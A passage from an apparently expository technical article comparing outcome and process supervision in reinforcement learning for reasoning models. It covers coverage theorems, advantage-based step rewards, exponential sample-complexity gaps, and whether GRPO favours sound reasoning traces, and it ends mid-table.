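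The Markov property rules out such pairing. The choice at X can't depend on how the attempt reached X, so the data contain all four combinations. If each route is equally common, half the attempts have a total error of +0.6 or −0.6, and the least-squares fit would reject these rewards. Errors can go undetected only if every common route into X has about the same error, say +0.3, and every common route out has about −0.3. These errors do no harm to any policy that uses only these common routes, because they cancel.

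Jia and colleagues turn this into their Change of Trajectory Measure Lemma:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f(y)^2]\;\lesssim\;H^3\,C_{\text{step}}(\pi)\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_D}[f(y)^2]$$

The proof has four steps.

1. Call a state good if there is a number c such that attempts in the data nearly always arrive with an error within η of c, and finish with a further error within η of −c. If a state isn't good, a sizeable share of the attempts through it must have a noticeable total error. Since large totals are rare in the data, so are bad states.
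2. Call a step good if it joins two good states, with numbers c and c′, and its own error is within 3η of c′ − c. When a step between two good states fails this test, most attempts through it have a total error of at least η. So bad steps are rare in the data too.
3. The new policy takes any given bad step at most C_step times as often as the data policy does. Adding up over H steps, the chance that its attempt contains a bad step grows by a factor of at most H·C_step.
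4. On an attempt with only good steps, the numbers c cancel from one step to the next. What remains is at most 3η per step, plus 2η for slight disagreement about the value of c at each state, or 5Hη in all.

The H³ comes from steps 3 and 4. Step 3 contributes one factor of H. Step 4 lets the total error grow by a factor proportional to H, which becomes H² when squared.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, found a shorter proof and a better bound. Let g(x_h) be the average error still to come when the data policy continues from state x_h. Define the surprise at step h as

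$$u_h=f(x_h,y_h)+g(x_{h+1})-g(x_h)$$

The total error is g(x₁) plus the sum of the surprises. By the Markov property, each surprise averages zero whatever happened before it. So when we square the total and take the average, all the products of different terms vanish:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_D}[f(y)^2]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_D}[g(x_1)^2]+\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi_D}[u_h^2]$$

Squared terms can't cancel each other, so if the left side is small, every surprise is small on average. Each surprise involves only one step, so step-level coverage is enough to carry the result over to a new policy. In the example with state X, g(X) is zero and each surprise is ±0.3, so the right side is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. The left side is 0.36 half the time and zero otherwise, which also averages 0.18.

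The new bound applies to the square of the average error under π, which is all Theorem 1 requires, and it has a factor of H where the original has H³. Using it in Theorem 1 replaces H^{3/2} with H^{1/2}.

### The remaining cost

Jia and colleagues describe outcome supervision as "no more statistically difficult" than process supervision in the abstract of their conference paper. Another version adds the qualification "up to polynomial factors in horizon", where the horizon is the number of steps. Ren and Xie show that this qualification is necessary in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026).

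They let each step earn up to 1, so the total over H steps can reach H, and they allow noise in the recorded total if it is right on average. Their algorithm gets within ε of the best policy from about H⁴·C_step/ε² attempts, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on the H⁴ factor in the worst case. The error bound has one more factor of H than with step rewards, so the learner needs about H² times as many attempts for the same accuracy. Ignoring constants, that is 400 times as many for 20 steps and 10,000 times as many for 100 steps.

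The problems used to prove the lower bound are otherwise easy. They have only two actions, every action has a fixed result, and the data cover the best policy well. The extra attempts are needed because the H rewards are combined into one number.

### Advantages as step rewards

Another way to get step feedback from final results is to try out each step. Let some policy μ finish the attempt many times from a given point, and see how often it succeeds. The average total after taking step y_h in state x_h and then following μ is the Q-function, Q^μ(x_h, y_h). The average from the state alone is the value, V^μ(x_h). The advantage is the difference:

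$$A^\mu(x_h,y_h)=Q^\mu(x_h,y_h)-V^\mu(x_h)$$

Developers have used both quantities as automatic step rewards. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage function of *any* policy μ, even a poor one, leads to the same best policy as the original reward. An advantage equals the step's own reward plus the expected value of the next state minus the value of the current one. Over a whole attempt the values in the middle cancel, leaving

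$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}A^\mu(x_h,y_h)\Big]=J(\pi)-J(\mu)$$

J(μ) does not depend on the policy being judged, so maximising the sum of advantages also maximises the expected total reward. Estimated advantages can be used instead, with a loss that depends on their error, the number of steps and how well the estimates cover the steps a policy might take.

Q-values don't cancel like this, because each one contains all the reward expected under μ from that point on, so adding them up counts later rewards several times. The paper gives a counterexample with three states. From the start, the learner moves to B or C and earns nothing for the move. At B it can earn 1 or 0, and at C it can earn 2/3 or 1/2. The best plan is to go to B and earn 1. The policy μ goes to B but picks the worse option in either state, so the Q-value of moving to B is 0 and the Q-value of moving to C is 1/2.

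| Route | True total | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, better option | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| B, worse option | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| C, better option | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| C, worse option | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

A learner that maximises the sum of Q-values goes to C and loses a third of the available reward. The sums of advantages equal the true totals because μ earns 0 here.

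The guarantee covers only a learner that adds up advantages over the whole attempt. In this example the move to C has an advantage of 1/2 and the move to B has 0, so a learner that took the highest advantage at each step would also end up at C. Q-values mislead here because μ acts poorly in the better state, so the counterexample doesn't show that they always mislead.

### When the learner collects its own attempts

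In RLVR the policy produces new attempts throughout training, so nobody can promise in advance that the data will cover what matters. Chen and colleagues extend the analysis to this case using coverability. Imagine choosing, for each step number, the single best distribution of data for covering every policy in the class at once. The coverability C_cov is the coverage coefficient that these ideal distributions would achieve:

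$$C_{\text{cov}}=\min_{\nu_1,\dots,\nu_H}\;\max_{\pi,\,h,\,x,\,y}\frac{d^{\pi}_h(x,y)}{\nu_h(x,y)}$$

C_cov is a property of the problem and the policy class, and the learner doesn't need to know the ideal distributions. In the 20-step chain, data split evenly between A and B at each step cover every policy with a coefficient of 2, so C_cov is 2.

With totals as its only feedback, their algorithm comes within ε of the best policy after roughly

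$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,d\,H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

attempts, where d measures the complexity of the functions the learner can represent. This is within a factor of about H of the bound for a comparable algorithm that sees step rewards. Chen and colleagues call the two kinds of feedback "almost" statistically equivalent when coverability is bounded. It isn't bounded in their two-step problem with an exponential cost, where C_cov also grows exponentially.

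The theorem assumes that those functions include the true reward function and the value function of the best policy, a condition known as realizability. It also assumes completeness, which means that if we average any candidate value function for the next step over the possible next states and add any candidate reward for the current step, the learner can still represent the result. When every action has a fixed result, as when a language model adds a token to its text, a simpler algorithm works without completeness or a separate reward model, though its bound contains H⁴ instead of H³.

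The fit-first method that works on fixed data can fail here. In the paper's example, only the second step matters, and the learner has two candidate reward functions:

| | First step | Second step, option 1 | Second step, option 2 | Total with option 1 | Total with option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| False candidate | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

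A learner that starts with the false candidate rates option 2 higher, so it takes option 2 and earns the 0.39 it predicted. It never tries option 1, so it never gets the data that would correct its error. The loss is only 0.01, but more training won't remove it. Chen and colleagues' algorithm avoids this error by choosing rewards and values together, favoring combinations that fit the data and predict a high total. The true rewards predict 0.40 for option 1, so the learner tries it.

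In all of these results, the learner sees every step and lacks only the step rewards. If it sees only the total reward, the number of attempts it needs must grow exponentially with H in the worst case, according to a 2026 result that *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) cites.

### Step rewards that ignore soundness

The theorems show that a learner can get a high total reward without step feedback, but not that its reasoning is sound. This is because the step rewards in these theorems can be any numbers that add up to the outcome reward, such as zero for every step but the last.

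Many other step rewards fit equally well. We can choose any number for a state in the middle of an attempt, add it to the reward of each step into that state and subtract it from the reward of each step out. Every total stays the same, so a least-squares fit can't identify the right version even with unlimited data. Advantages result from such a shift, with V^μ(x) as the number for each state.

The minibus problem shows how far such rewards can be from a teacher's marks. Let μ be the solver whose two errors cancel, so that it always writes 32, then 37. If someone hands it the correct product, it still forgets to pay back the borrowed ten, writes 42 − 5 = 47 and fails. The advantages are:

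| First line | Second line | Answer check | Advantages | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 14 = 32 | 32 − 5 = 37 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 3 × 14 = 42 | 42 − 5 = 37 | 1 | −1, +1 | 0 |
| 3 × 14 = 42 | 42 − 5 = 47 | 0 | −1, 0 | −1 |
| 3 × 14 = 32 | 32 − 5 = 27 | 0 | 0, −1 | −1 |

The correct product gets −1 and the false one gets 0. In the last row, a correct subtraction also gets −1. These are valid process rewards by the theorem's standard, because the two attempts with the right answer tie for first place, as they do under the answer check. One of those two attempts is a false positive, so the rewards don't favour the sound one.

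A better solver would give more sensible marks. If μ got the product right half the time and always subtracted correctly, the line with 42 would have an advantage of +0.5 and the line with 32 an advantage of −0.5. But the theorem holds for both solvers, so it can't justify trusting either one's marks.

The theorem would bear on soundness if the total counted the true steps in a trace, but an answer check can't supply that total.

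### When one wrong step spoils the answer

The theorems also assume that the outcome is a sum. In much of mathematics a single mistake ruins the answer, so the outcome is closer to a product, which is 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. Ren and Xie prove that with this kind of outcome, any learner working from fixed data may need on the order of 2^H attempts, even if every action has a fixed result and the data cover each step well.

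To see why, suppose that one option at each step of the 20-step chain is correct, and that the data policy still chooses by coin flip. If the feedback is the number of correct steps, each attempt gives a linear equation. The 21 unknowns that matter are the difference between A and B at each step and a base level, and a few more than 21 random attempts will normally determine them all. If the feedback only shows whether all 20 steps were correct, about one attempt in a million succeeds, and each failure rules out just one of the million possible sequences. C_step for the correct policy is 2 in both cases.

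We can still write an all-or-nothing check as a sum by putting the whole reward on the last step. That reward depends on all the earlier choices, so the state has to include them. The data policy then reaches the correct final state and takes the correct last step only once in 2²⁰ attempts, which raises C_step to 1,048,576. Theorem 1 applies again, but the exponential factor is now in the coverage coefficient.

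### When the state is the whole trace

Language models fall into this second case. The state before each token is the problem plus everything the model has written so far, so once two traces differ, they never reach the same state again. At the last token, the state and step together make up the entire attempt, so C_step equals C_attempt.

Jia and colleagues point this out in their analysis of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of attempts in which one is preferred to the other. They extend the lemma to such pairs and replace attempt-level coverage with step-level coverage in the bound for DPO. They note that the two kinds of coverage are essentially the same for token-by-token text, and that the improvement applies in settings such as robotics, where different routes can lead to the same state. Coverability has the same problem, because C_cov for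 20 two-way choices is also 2²⁰ if the state is the whole prefix and the policy class can produce any sequence.

The lemma is weak here because it relies on mixing routes that pass through a common state. In the minibus problem, the subtraction shouldn't depend on how the solver arrived at 42. If a model treated every trace that reached 42 in the same way, those traces would share a state, and step-level coverage could be much better than attempt-level coverage. But a language model's next step can depend on its whole trace, including the earlier lines that it may not ignore.

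Yuan and colleagues built a training method for language models on their version of the lemma. It fits a single equation for each whole attempt and needs only the final reward. Starting from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with four attempts per problem, it reached 30.5% on the 2024 AIME, against 28.9% for GRPO. So an objective for whole attempts can work in practice, but the guarantee behind it has the same weakness, because Yuan and colleagues define the state as the full text so far, which makes their step-level coverage a comparison of whole attempts. Their tests also measure only final answers.

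The attempt-level coverage coefficient isn't always large, because a base model's attempts are far from random guesses. Suppose the data come from the base model and the target is the filtered model, meaning the base model conditioned on being right. On a problem that the base model solves with probability p, the filtered model makes each right attempt 1/p times as likely, so the coefficient is 1/p. At the running example's 41% accuracy, the coefficient is about 2.4. If the target is instead the base model conditioned on being both right and sound, as 27% of its attempts are, the coefficient is about 3.7. On a problem that the base model solves soundly once in 10,000 attempts, the coefficient for that target is 10,000, and the lemma can't reduce it.

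## Theorems that find a large gap

In the coverage theorems, the upper bound on how many attempts a learner needs with answer feedback can grow exponentially when good attempts are rare, but an upper bound doesn't show that the learner really needs that many. A small search problem shows how it could. Suppose a task takes ten steps with four options at each, and only one sequence of choices leads to the right answer. There are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences, so a learner that guesses blindly and finds out only whether its final answer was right will need about a million attempts, on average, to succeed once.

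If a grader instead points out the first wrong step in each attempt, the learner can keep everything before that step and guess again from there. Each step takes four guesses on average, so all ten take about forty. An eleventh step would raise the number of attempts needed with answer feedback to over four million, but would add only about four guesses with step feedback.

Both learners find the same path and differ only in how many samples they need to find it. No unsound trace can reach the right answer in this task, so b, the chance of a right answer given an unsound trace, is zero.

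The figure of a million also depends on the model guessing blindly. A model that picks the right option half the time at each step succeeds about once in 1,024 attempts, and one that picks it 80% of the time succeeds about once in nine.

### A tree with one correct path

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, prove a version of this for a training algorithm. Their task is a tree with H steps, two options at each step and a single correct path. With H = 20, it has the same 1,048,576 sequences as the ten-step task. The policy stores separate probabilities for every point in the tree and starts with 50–50 odds everywhere. It makes one attempt per round and then updates:

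$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(\eta\,\hat q_t(x,y)\big)$$

Here x is the problem plus the steps taken so far, y is an option for the next step, η is the learning rate and q̂_t is the credit for that option in round t. If the answer is right, every step of the attempt gets a credit of 1. If the answer is wrong, answer feedback gives no credit to any step, while step feedback gives each step before the first error a credit of α, a number between 0 and 1.

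Let N be the number of attempts until the policy succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε, for some ε below 1/2. The theorem gives these bounds on its average:

$$\mathbb{E}[N_{\text{answer}}]\ge\Omega\!\left(\frac{2^H}{\eta H}\right),\qquad \mathbb{E}[N_{\text{step}}]\le O\!\left(\frac{H}{\eta\,\alpha}\log\frac{H}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

The symbols Ω and O mean "at least" and "at most" up to a constant factor.

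The lower bound holds because failed attempts change nothing under answer feedback. After k successes, the policy picks the right option at each step of the path with probability 1/(1 + e^(−ηk)), so the next success takes (1 + e^(−ηk))^H attempts on average. For H = 20 and η = 1, the waits look like this:

| Successes so far | Chance of the right option at each step | Average attempts until the next success |
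|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1,048,576 |
| 1 | 73% | 526 |
| 2 | 88% | 13 |
| 3 | 95% | 3 |

Nearly all the attempts that training needs come before the first success, which takes 2^H attempts on average whatever the learning rate. So when ηH is large, the theorem's bound is well below the number actually needed.

With step feedback, the policy learns the path in order, starting with the first step. Once it nearly always gets the first h − 1 steps right, nearly every attempt tests step h, and at least half of those attempts pick the right option. Each correct pick raises the option's log-odds by at least ηα. About log(H/ε)/(ηα) correct picks make the step reliable, and the policy can then learn the next one. For H = 20, η = 1, α = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the expression in the upper bound is about 212.

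Liu and colleagues prove the lower bound only for this update rule, but a better rule wouldn't help much. Each failure rules out only one path, so if every path is equally likely to be correct, any learner has to try about half of them on average before it succeeds.

The result therefore depends on there being only one correct path and on an initial policy that contains no information about which path is correct. The tree also contains no easier problems from which a model could learn the steps. The result is consistent with the coverage theorems, because the coverage coefficient for the correct path is 2^H here.

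The step-feedback bound also assumes a grader that never misplaces the first error. Liu and colleagues used a process reward model, a learned model that scores individual steps, to find the first error in attempts with wrong answers. On 1,700 wrong solutions from ProcessBench, it located the first error exactly in 63.2%, placed it too early or found no error in 29.5%, and placed it too late in 7.3%. Placing the error too early denies credit to some correct steps, while placing it too late rewards a false step. If the reward model kept missing the same kind of mistake, training could reinforce that mistake, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

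Failed attempts often contain useful work. Liu and colleagues examined 3,000 wrong attempts from the training of a 4-billion-parameter model and found that 88% had at least one correct step before the first error. On 8 of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME, all 32 of the model's full attempts failed, but at least one continuation from the correct beginning of a failed attempt succeeded. This comparison favours the continuations, because the researchers sampled 32 from each correct beginning, which allowed up to 1,024 per problem against 32 full attempts.

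The gains from training were much smaller than the theorem might suggest. Averaged over eight mathematics benchmarks, the method reached 35.4% final-answer accuracy with a 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 33.7% for GRPO. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it reached 38.0%, compared with 36.6%. Some of this gain came from dropping GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which by itself raised GRPO to 34.0% and 37.0%. One likely reason for the small difference is that these models already do better than blind guessing before training. The smaller one answered 20.2% of the benchmark problems correctly at that stage, so answer feedback had correct answers to reward on many problems.

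Rewarding the whole correct beginning also had the side effect of teaching the model to split its work into many short steps. In one example, it used 26 steps for a problem that otherwise took four. The researchers reduced this splitting by withholding the reward from the last part of the correct beginning.

The method also gives full reward to every attempt with a right answer, without checking its steps. It can help a model find right answers sooner, but it does nothing to remove false positives.

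### How a total can hide its parts

An exponential gap can arise in a problem with only two steps. In Chen and colleagues' example, the difficulty comes from the number of options and from the rewards for the two steps, which almost cancel when added.

The problem has a large collection of unit vectors in d dimensions, or arrows of equal length pointing in different directions. One of them, v, is the hidden target. The inner product ⟨a, v⟩ measures how closely an arrow a points in the same direction as v. It is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The arrows are spread out enough that any two different ones have an inner product of at most 2/3.

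At the first step the learner picks an arrow a, and the next state simply records that choice. At the second step it picks again, but this choice has no effect. The average rewards are

$$r_1=\tfrac13\Big[1+\langle a,v\rangle+\max\!\big(0,\langle a,v\rangle-\tfrac23\big)\Big],\qquad r_2=\tfrac13\Big[1-\langle a,v\rangle\Big]$$

When we add them, the two ⟨a, v⟩ terms cancel:

$$r_1+r_2=\tfrac23+\tfrac13\max\!\big(0,\langle a,v\rangle-\tfrac23\big)$$

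The last term is zero for every arrow except v itself. The table shows four possible choices.

| Inner product with the target | Reward at step 1 | Reward at step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.167 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 0.6 | 0.533 | 0.133 | 0.667 |
| 1 (the target) | 0.778 | 0 | 0.778 |

A learner that receives only the total cannot tell that an arrow at 0.6 is closer to the target than one at −0.5. The feedback is also noisy, because the learner sees only a 1 or a 0, and the total is the probability of a 1. So it has to test the arrows one by one, several times each. Every arrow except the target scores about 0.11 less than the target, so a policy within 0.1 of the best must pick the target at least a tenth of the time.

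The number of arrows can grow like 1.5^(d/2), which is about 640 million for d = 100 and about 4 × 10¹⁷ for d = 200. This gives the lower bound of e^(Ω(d)) attempts, where the exponent grows at least in proportion to d.

With step rewards, every attempt gives the learner information about the target v. The quantity 1/3 − r₂ equals ⟨a, v⟩/3, so the second reward is a noisy measurement of how far v points in direction a. By combining measurements in different directions, the learner can estimate v more and more accurately, even if it has never tried v. This is a linear bandit, a problem in which the average reward is a linear function of the choice, and known algorithms get within ε of the best policy after roughly d²/ε² attempts. For ε = 0.1, that is about a million attempts at d = 100 and four million at d = 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

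The gap comes from the cancellation and the huge number of first choices. It arises even though the learner is given the rules for moving between states and its candidate reward functions include the true ones. Data that covered every policy would have to include every arrow, so the positive theorem of Chen and colleagues also gives an exponential bound here.

The step-reward algorithm avoids that bound because it uses the shape of the reward function to infer the value of arrows it hasn't tried, so it doesn't need to cover every choice. Adding the rewards destroys that shape. If both rewards were exactly linear, their total would be linear too, and earlier work had found efficient algorithms for learning from such totals. The departure from linearity here is small, with the slope of r₁ changing from 1/3 to 2/3 as an arrow gets close to the target.

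These step rewards have little in common with a teacher's marks, since the best first choice earns nothing at the second step and a bad one earns up to two thirds of a point there. The theorem proves a gap in the number of attempts needed to earn a high total reward, and it doesn't address whether the reasoning is sound. The gap also depends on the step rewards containing more information than their sum, which they don't when the whole reward comes from an answer check at the last step.

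### Learning a verifier

*The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis, asks how many labelled examples a learner needs to build a verifier. Each example contains a problem and a complete chain of n steps. With process supervision the learner also gets a correct-or-incorrect label for each step, and with outcome supervision it gets only the final answer's label. The verifier must then decide whether a new chain reaches the right answer. The thesis states that the learner needs more examples with outcome supervision, by a factor of

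$$\frac{T_{\text{outcome}}}{T_{\text{process}}}=\Theta\!\left(\frac{n}{\ln n}\right)$$

where Θ means that the two sides grow at the same rate. Even a perfect verifier of this kind would accept false positives, because its task is to predict whether the answer is right.

The claim depends on a condition called chain non-redundancy, which requires the class of possible solvers to include at least two that always give the same distribution of final answers but differ at some intermediate step. For example, one solver might work out 3 × 14 as 14 + 14 + 14 and another as 30 + 12. According to the thesis, the gap exists exactly when this condition holds. If the answers already determine the steps, labels on the steps add no information.

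The argument uses n solvers, each with a higher error rate at a different hidden step. Their error rates at the other steps are slightly lower, so all of them have the same overall success rate. A learner with step labels can see which step is weak, but a learner with only answer labels has to search for it.

The idea is reasonable, but the bounds in the thesis don't lead to the stated ratio. Write κ for the complexity of the class of solvers and T for the number of examples. The main theorem gives these bounds on the verifier's error:

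$$\text{err}_{\text{process}}\le\frac{\kappa\,n\ln(T/n)}{T},\qquad \text{err}_{\text{outcome}}\ge\frac{\kappa\,n\ln T}{T}$$

These bounds differ only inside the logarithm. If we fix a target error and solve for T, the ratio they guarantee grows at most logarithmically with n. With n = 20, κ = 10 and a target error of 0.15, the ratio is about 1.6, whereas n/ln n gives 6.7. The longer proof in the appendix has a different problem. For a target error τ, it gives sample sizes proportional to n·log(1/τ)/τ for process supervision and n/τ for outcome supervision, which would mean that outcome supervision needs fewer examples despite providing fewer labels. So the factors of 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100 are unproved predictions.

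The thesis also compares the formula with data from MATH, a collection of competition problems. The average chain there has 14.3 steps, for which n/ln n is about 5.4. Adjusting for errors in the step labels lowers this to 4.1. The observed ratio was 4.8, with a margin of 0.3, for a target verifier error of 15%. This is evidence that step labels saved a lot of examples in that experiment, but a single ratio at one average length can't establish a growth rate, since the formula n/3 would also predict 4.8.

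The thesis then says that the ratio "transfers directly" to reinforcement learning, so that an agent with step rewards would need fewer attempts by the same factor. Its only support for this is that step rewards resemble step labels, which isn't a proof. A learner building a verifier is given its examples, but a reinforcement learner has to produce attempts worth learning from. In the tree of Liu and colleagues, the gap is exponential because even one such attempt is hard to produce, so no single ratio can hold for reinforcement learning in general. A restricted version might be true, but it would need its own proof and assumptions about exploration.

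Even if an n/ln n ratio were proved, it would fit within the polynomial factors that Jia and colleagues allow. Their results also concern learning a policy, not a verifier.

### Learning from worked solutions

Showing a learner complete solutions can also help. In the ten-step task, one worked solution reveals the whole path, so the learner doesn't need even the forty guesses. Unlike step feedback, which evaluates steps the learner has already found, a worked solution can contain steps the learner would almost never try.

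Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, measure how much such solutions help. They assume that a fixed rule h* produces a trace and an answer for every problem. The learner sees examples of both and tries to pick the rule from a set of candidates, but its test score depends only on its final answers. Their central quantity is

$$I(\varepsilon)=\inf_{h:\;\text{answer error}>\varepsilon}\;-\ln\Pr_x\big[h\text{ and }h^*\text{ give the same trace and answer}\big]$$

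The infimum, written inf, is the smallest value over all candidates that get more than a fraction ε of the answers wrong. It corresponds to whichever of these candidates is hardest to detect.

For a finite set of candidates, the role of this quantity is easy to see. A bad candidate agrees with one random example with probability at most e^(−I), and so with m independent examples with probability at most e^(−mI). If there are K candidates, the chance that any bad one survives is at most K·e^(−mI). To keep this below δ, it is enough to have

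$$m\ge\frac{\ln K+\ln(1/\delta)}{I(\varepsilon)}$$

The corresponding bound for answers alone has roughly ε in place of I(ε). Agreeing on both the trace and the answer is never more likely than agreeing on the answer, so I(ε) is always at least ε.

Suppose there are a million candidates, and every candidate that gets more than 1% of answers wrong also writes a different trace from h* at least half the time. Then I(0.01) is at least 0.69, and about 25 examples with traces are enough for 95% confidence, compared with about 1,670 with answers only. If the bad candidates differed from h* only in their answers, the traces wouldn't help.

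The solver whose errors cancel in the minibus problem shows where the saving comes from. A single example that includes the step "3 × 14 = 42" rules it out, but an example with only the answer can't, because the solver also gets 37.

But this method rules out any candidate whose trace differs from the demonstrated one, even if its reasoning is just as sound. The theory also doesn't require the demonstrated traces to be sound. If h* were the solver with the cancelling errors, its traces would still help the learner reproduce its answers. So the theorem's gap is in the number of examples needed to predict answers, and any benefit to soundness depends on how sound the demonstrations are.

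Altabaa and colleagues also prove lower bounds that involve the same quantity. In simulations with two simple families of rules, the number of examples needed closely matched their predictions.

### How the length of the trace matters

Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, study what happens as traces get longer, which the bound of Altabaa and colleagues doesn't directly show. They use a framework that Joshi and colleagues introduced in 2025. A fixed rule adds one token, either 0 or 1, based on the text so far. After T repetitions, the last token is the answer. The learner sees either all T tokens or only the last one, and again its score depends only on the final answer.

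The difficulty of learning a rule that gives one of two outputs depends on the VC dimension of the set of candidates. This is the largest number of inputs on which the candidates can produce every possible pattern of outputs. Hanneke and colleagues prove that if the VC dimension for a single step is finite, a learner with full traces gets its error below ε with confidence 1 − δ from at most

$$\frac{c}{\varepsilon}\Big(\log\frac1\varepsilon+\log\frac1\delta\Big)$$

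examples. The constant c depends on the set of rules but not on T, so making the traces a thousand times longer doesn't increase the bound. Earlier work had left open a logarithmic dependence on T. The constant may be very large, because in the worst case the proof's value for it grows exponentially with the VC dimension. For many natural sets of rules, such as linear classifiers, it is far smaller.

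With only final answers to learn from, the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to T, but no faster. Hanneke and colleagues prove that nearly any pattern of growth between constant and linear can occur, including the square root of T or its logarithm. Going from 20 steps to 2,000 could therefore multiply the number of examples needed by 100, multiply it by 10, or barely change it, depending on the set of rules. They also prove that no single dimension of the set of rules, analogous to VC dimension in ordinary learning, can identify every case where growth is slower than linear.

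The linear growth here is consistent with the million attempts in the ten-step task because the learner receives different information in the two settings. In this framework, it gets the right answers to many different problems. One rule with limited complexity produced all these answers, so each one narrows down what the rule can be. In the ten-step task, the learner finds out only that its latest guess at a single problem was wrong.

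RLVR lies somewhere between these cases. On a yes-or-no question, a score of 0 shows that the other answer is right, so an answer check gives as much information about the answer as a labelled example does. But if the answer could be any whole number up to a million, a score of 0 rules out only one possibility. For both kinds of question, an RLVR learner sees only its own traces.

Coverage doesn't limit these results, because the learner doesn't have to find good actions by trial and error. The training problems come from the same distribution as the test problems, and every example includes the right answer. The theorems about demonstrations therefore don't conflict with those about coverage, even when their rates are very different.

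### The price of leaving out the steps

Language models sample each token from a probability distribution. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) extends the framework to rules that generate tokens this way. The learner must predict the *probability* that the last of M tokens is 1, and its error is the average KL divergence between the true probability and its prediction. A full trace is less informative than in the deterministic case because it shows only one random draw at each step and not the probabilities behind it.

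Their upper bound limits how much a learner can lose by not seeing the steps. For any set of rules, with the confidence level held fixed,

$$m_{\text{answer}}(\varepsilon)\;\le\;C\,\frac{M}{\varepsilon}\,\big(1+m_{\text{trace}}(c\,\varepsilon)\big)$$

where m is the number of examples needed and C and c are universal constants. If a learner can do well with a moderate number of full traces, it can also do well with answers only, at a cost that is larger by a factor of order M/ε. For M = 1,000 and ε = 0.1 that factor is 10,000, before the constant. Doron-Arad and colleagues also construct sets of rules for which a learner really has to pay a factor of this order, so no general theorem can improve on it by much.

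The bound compares answer-only learning at error ε with trace learning at the stricter error cε. The stricter error is necessary because, at the same error, the ratio between the two can exceed M/ε by an arbitrarily large factor. The upper bound implies that this can happen only when learning from traces is far harder at cε than at ε. The examples that show it are artificial because the set of rules depends on the chosen error, so we can infer little from them about how a particular model class behaves over a range of accuracies.

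They also analyse a logistic rule, which is closer to practice. It computes a weighted sum of the last d tokens, adds a constant, and converts the result into a probability for the next token. With M = d² steps, about d/ε full traces are enough, while a learner that sees only final answers needs about d²/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors in both cases. For d = 100, traces reduce the number of examples by a factor of about 100.

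For the same logistic rules, they also find a gap in computing time. Their proof relies on the learning-parity-with-noise assumption, which is standard in cryptography. It states that no efficient algorithm can find a hidden subset of bits from examples labeled by whether the subset contains an odd number of 1s, when some of the labels are wrong. If this holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn the logistic rules from answers alone for all trace lengths up to d, even to a fixed accuracy. With full traces, a polynomial-time algorithm exists. The sample bounds in the coverage theorems don't reflect this gap, because they put no limit on how long the learner may compute.

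## Which reasoning steps answer feedback strengthens

A model in training often has several ways to reach a right answer, some sound and some not, and each update makes some of them more common. Wen and colleagues prove that GRPO favours sound traces on average if they lead to right answers more often than unsound ones do. Their theorem assumes that a is greater than b, that the group of attempts is large enough for its average to be reliable, and that the group contains both right and wrong answers. Then

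$$\mathbb{E}[A\mid\text{sound}]=\frac{(1-s)(a-b)}{\sigma}>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}[A\mid\text{unsound}]=\frac{-s\,(a-b)}{\sigma}<0$$

where A is the advantage and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards.

In the proof, a sound trace earns a on average and an unsound trace earns b, so the group's mean reward is μ = s·a + (1 − s)·b. Subtracting the mean gives a − μ = (1 − s)(a − b) for sound traces and b − μ = −s(a − b) for unsound ones. GRPO then divides both by σ, which is √(μ(1 − μ)) when rewards are 0 or 1, but this doesn't change their signs.

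In the running example, with s = 0.3, a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, the mean is 0.41 and σ is about 0.49. Sound traces get an average advantage of +1.00 and unsound traces get −0.43. GRPO scores each trace only by its final answer, giving +1.20 to right answers and −0.83 to wrong ones, so unsound traces average below zero only because four in five of them end in a wrong answer. In every hundred attempts, the 14 false positives (unsound traces with right answers) get the same +1.20 as the 27 sound traces that end in a right answer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, notes that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

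Wen and colleagues conclude that the share of sound traces "increases monotonically" during training. This requires that a stay above b and that a positive average advantage make sound traces more common, but the proof doesn't establish either condition.

### Whether sound traces keep their advantage

Wen and colleagues expect a to rise and b to fall as training removes spurious routes to the answer, which would widen the gap between them. They don't prove this, and on a single problem GRPO instead raises b by keeping the unsound traces that happen to reach the right answer.

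Suppose that training can adjust each attempt separately, and that it has made every right attempt w times as likely, relative to the wrong ones, as in the base model. The running example then develops like this:

| w | Accuracy | a | b | Sound share s | Average advantage of a sound trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.90 | 0.20 | 30% | +1.00 |
| 4 | 74% | 0.97 | 0.50 | 50% | +0.54 |
| 16 | 92% | 0.99 | 0.80 | 61% | +0.27 |
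| 64 | 98% | 1.00 | 0.94 | 65% | +0.14 |

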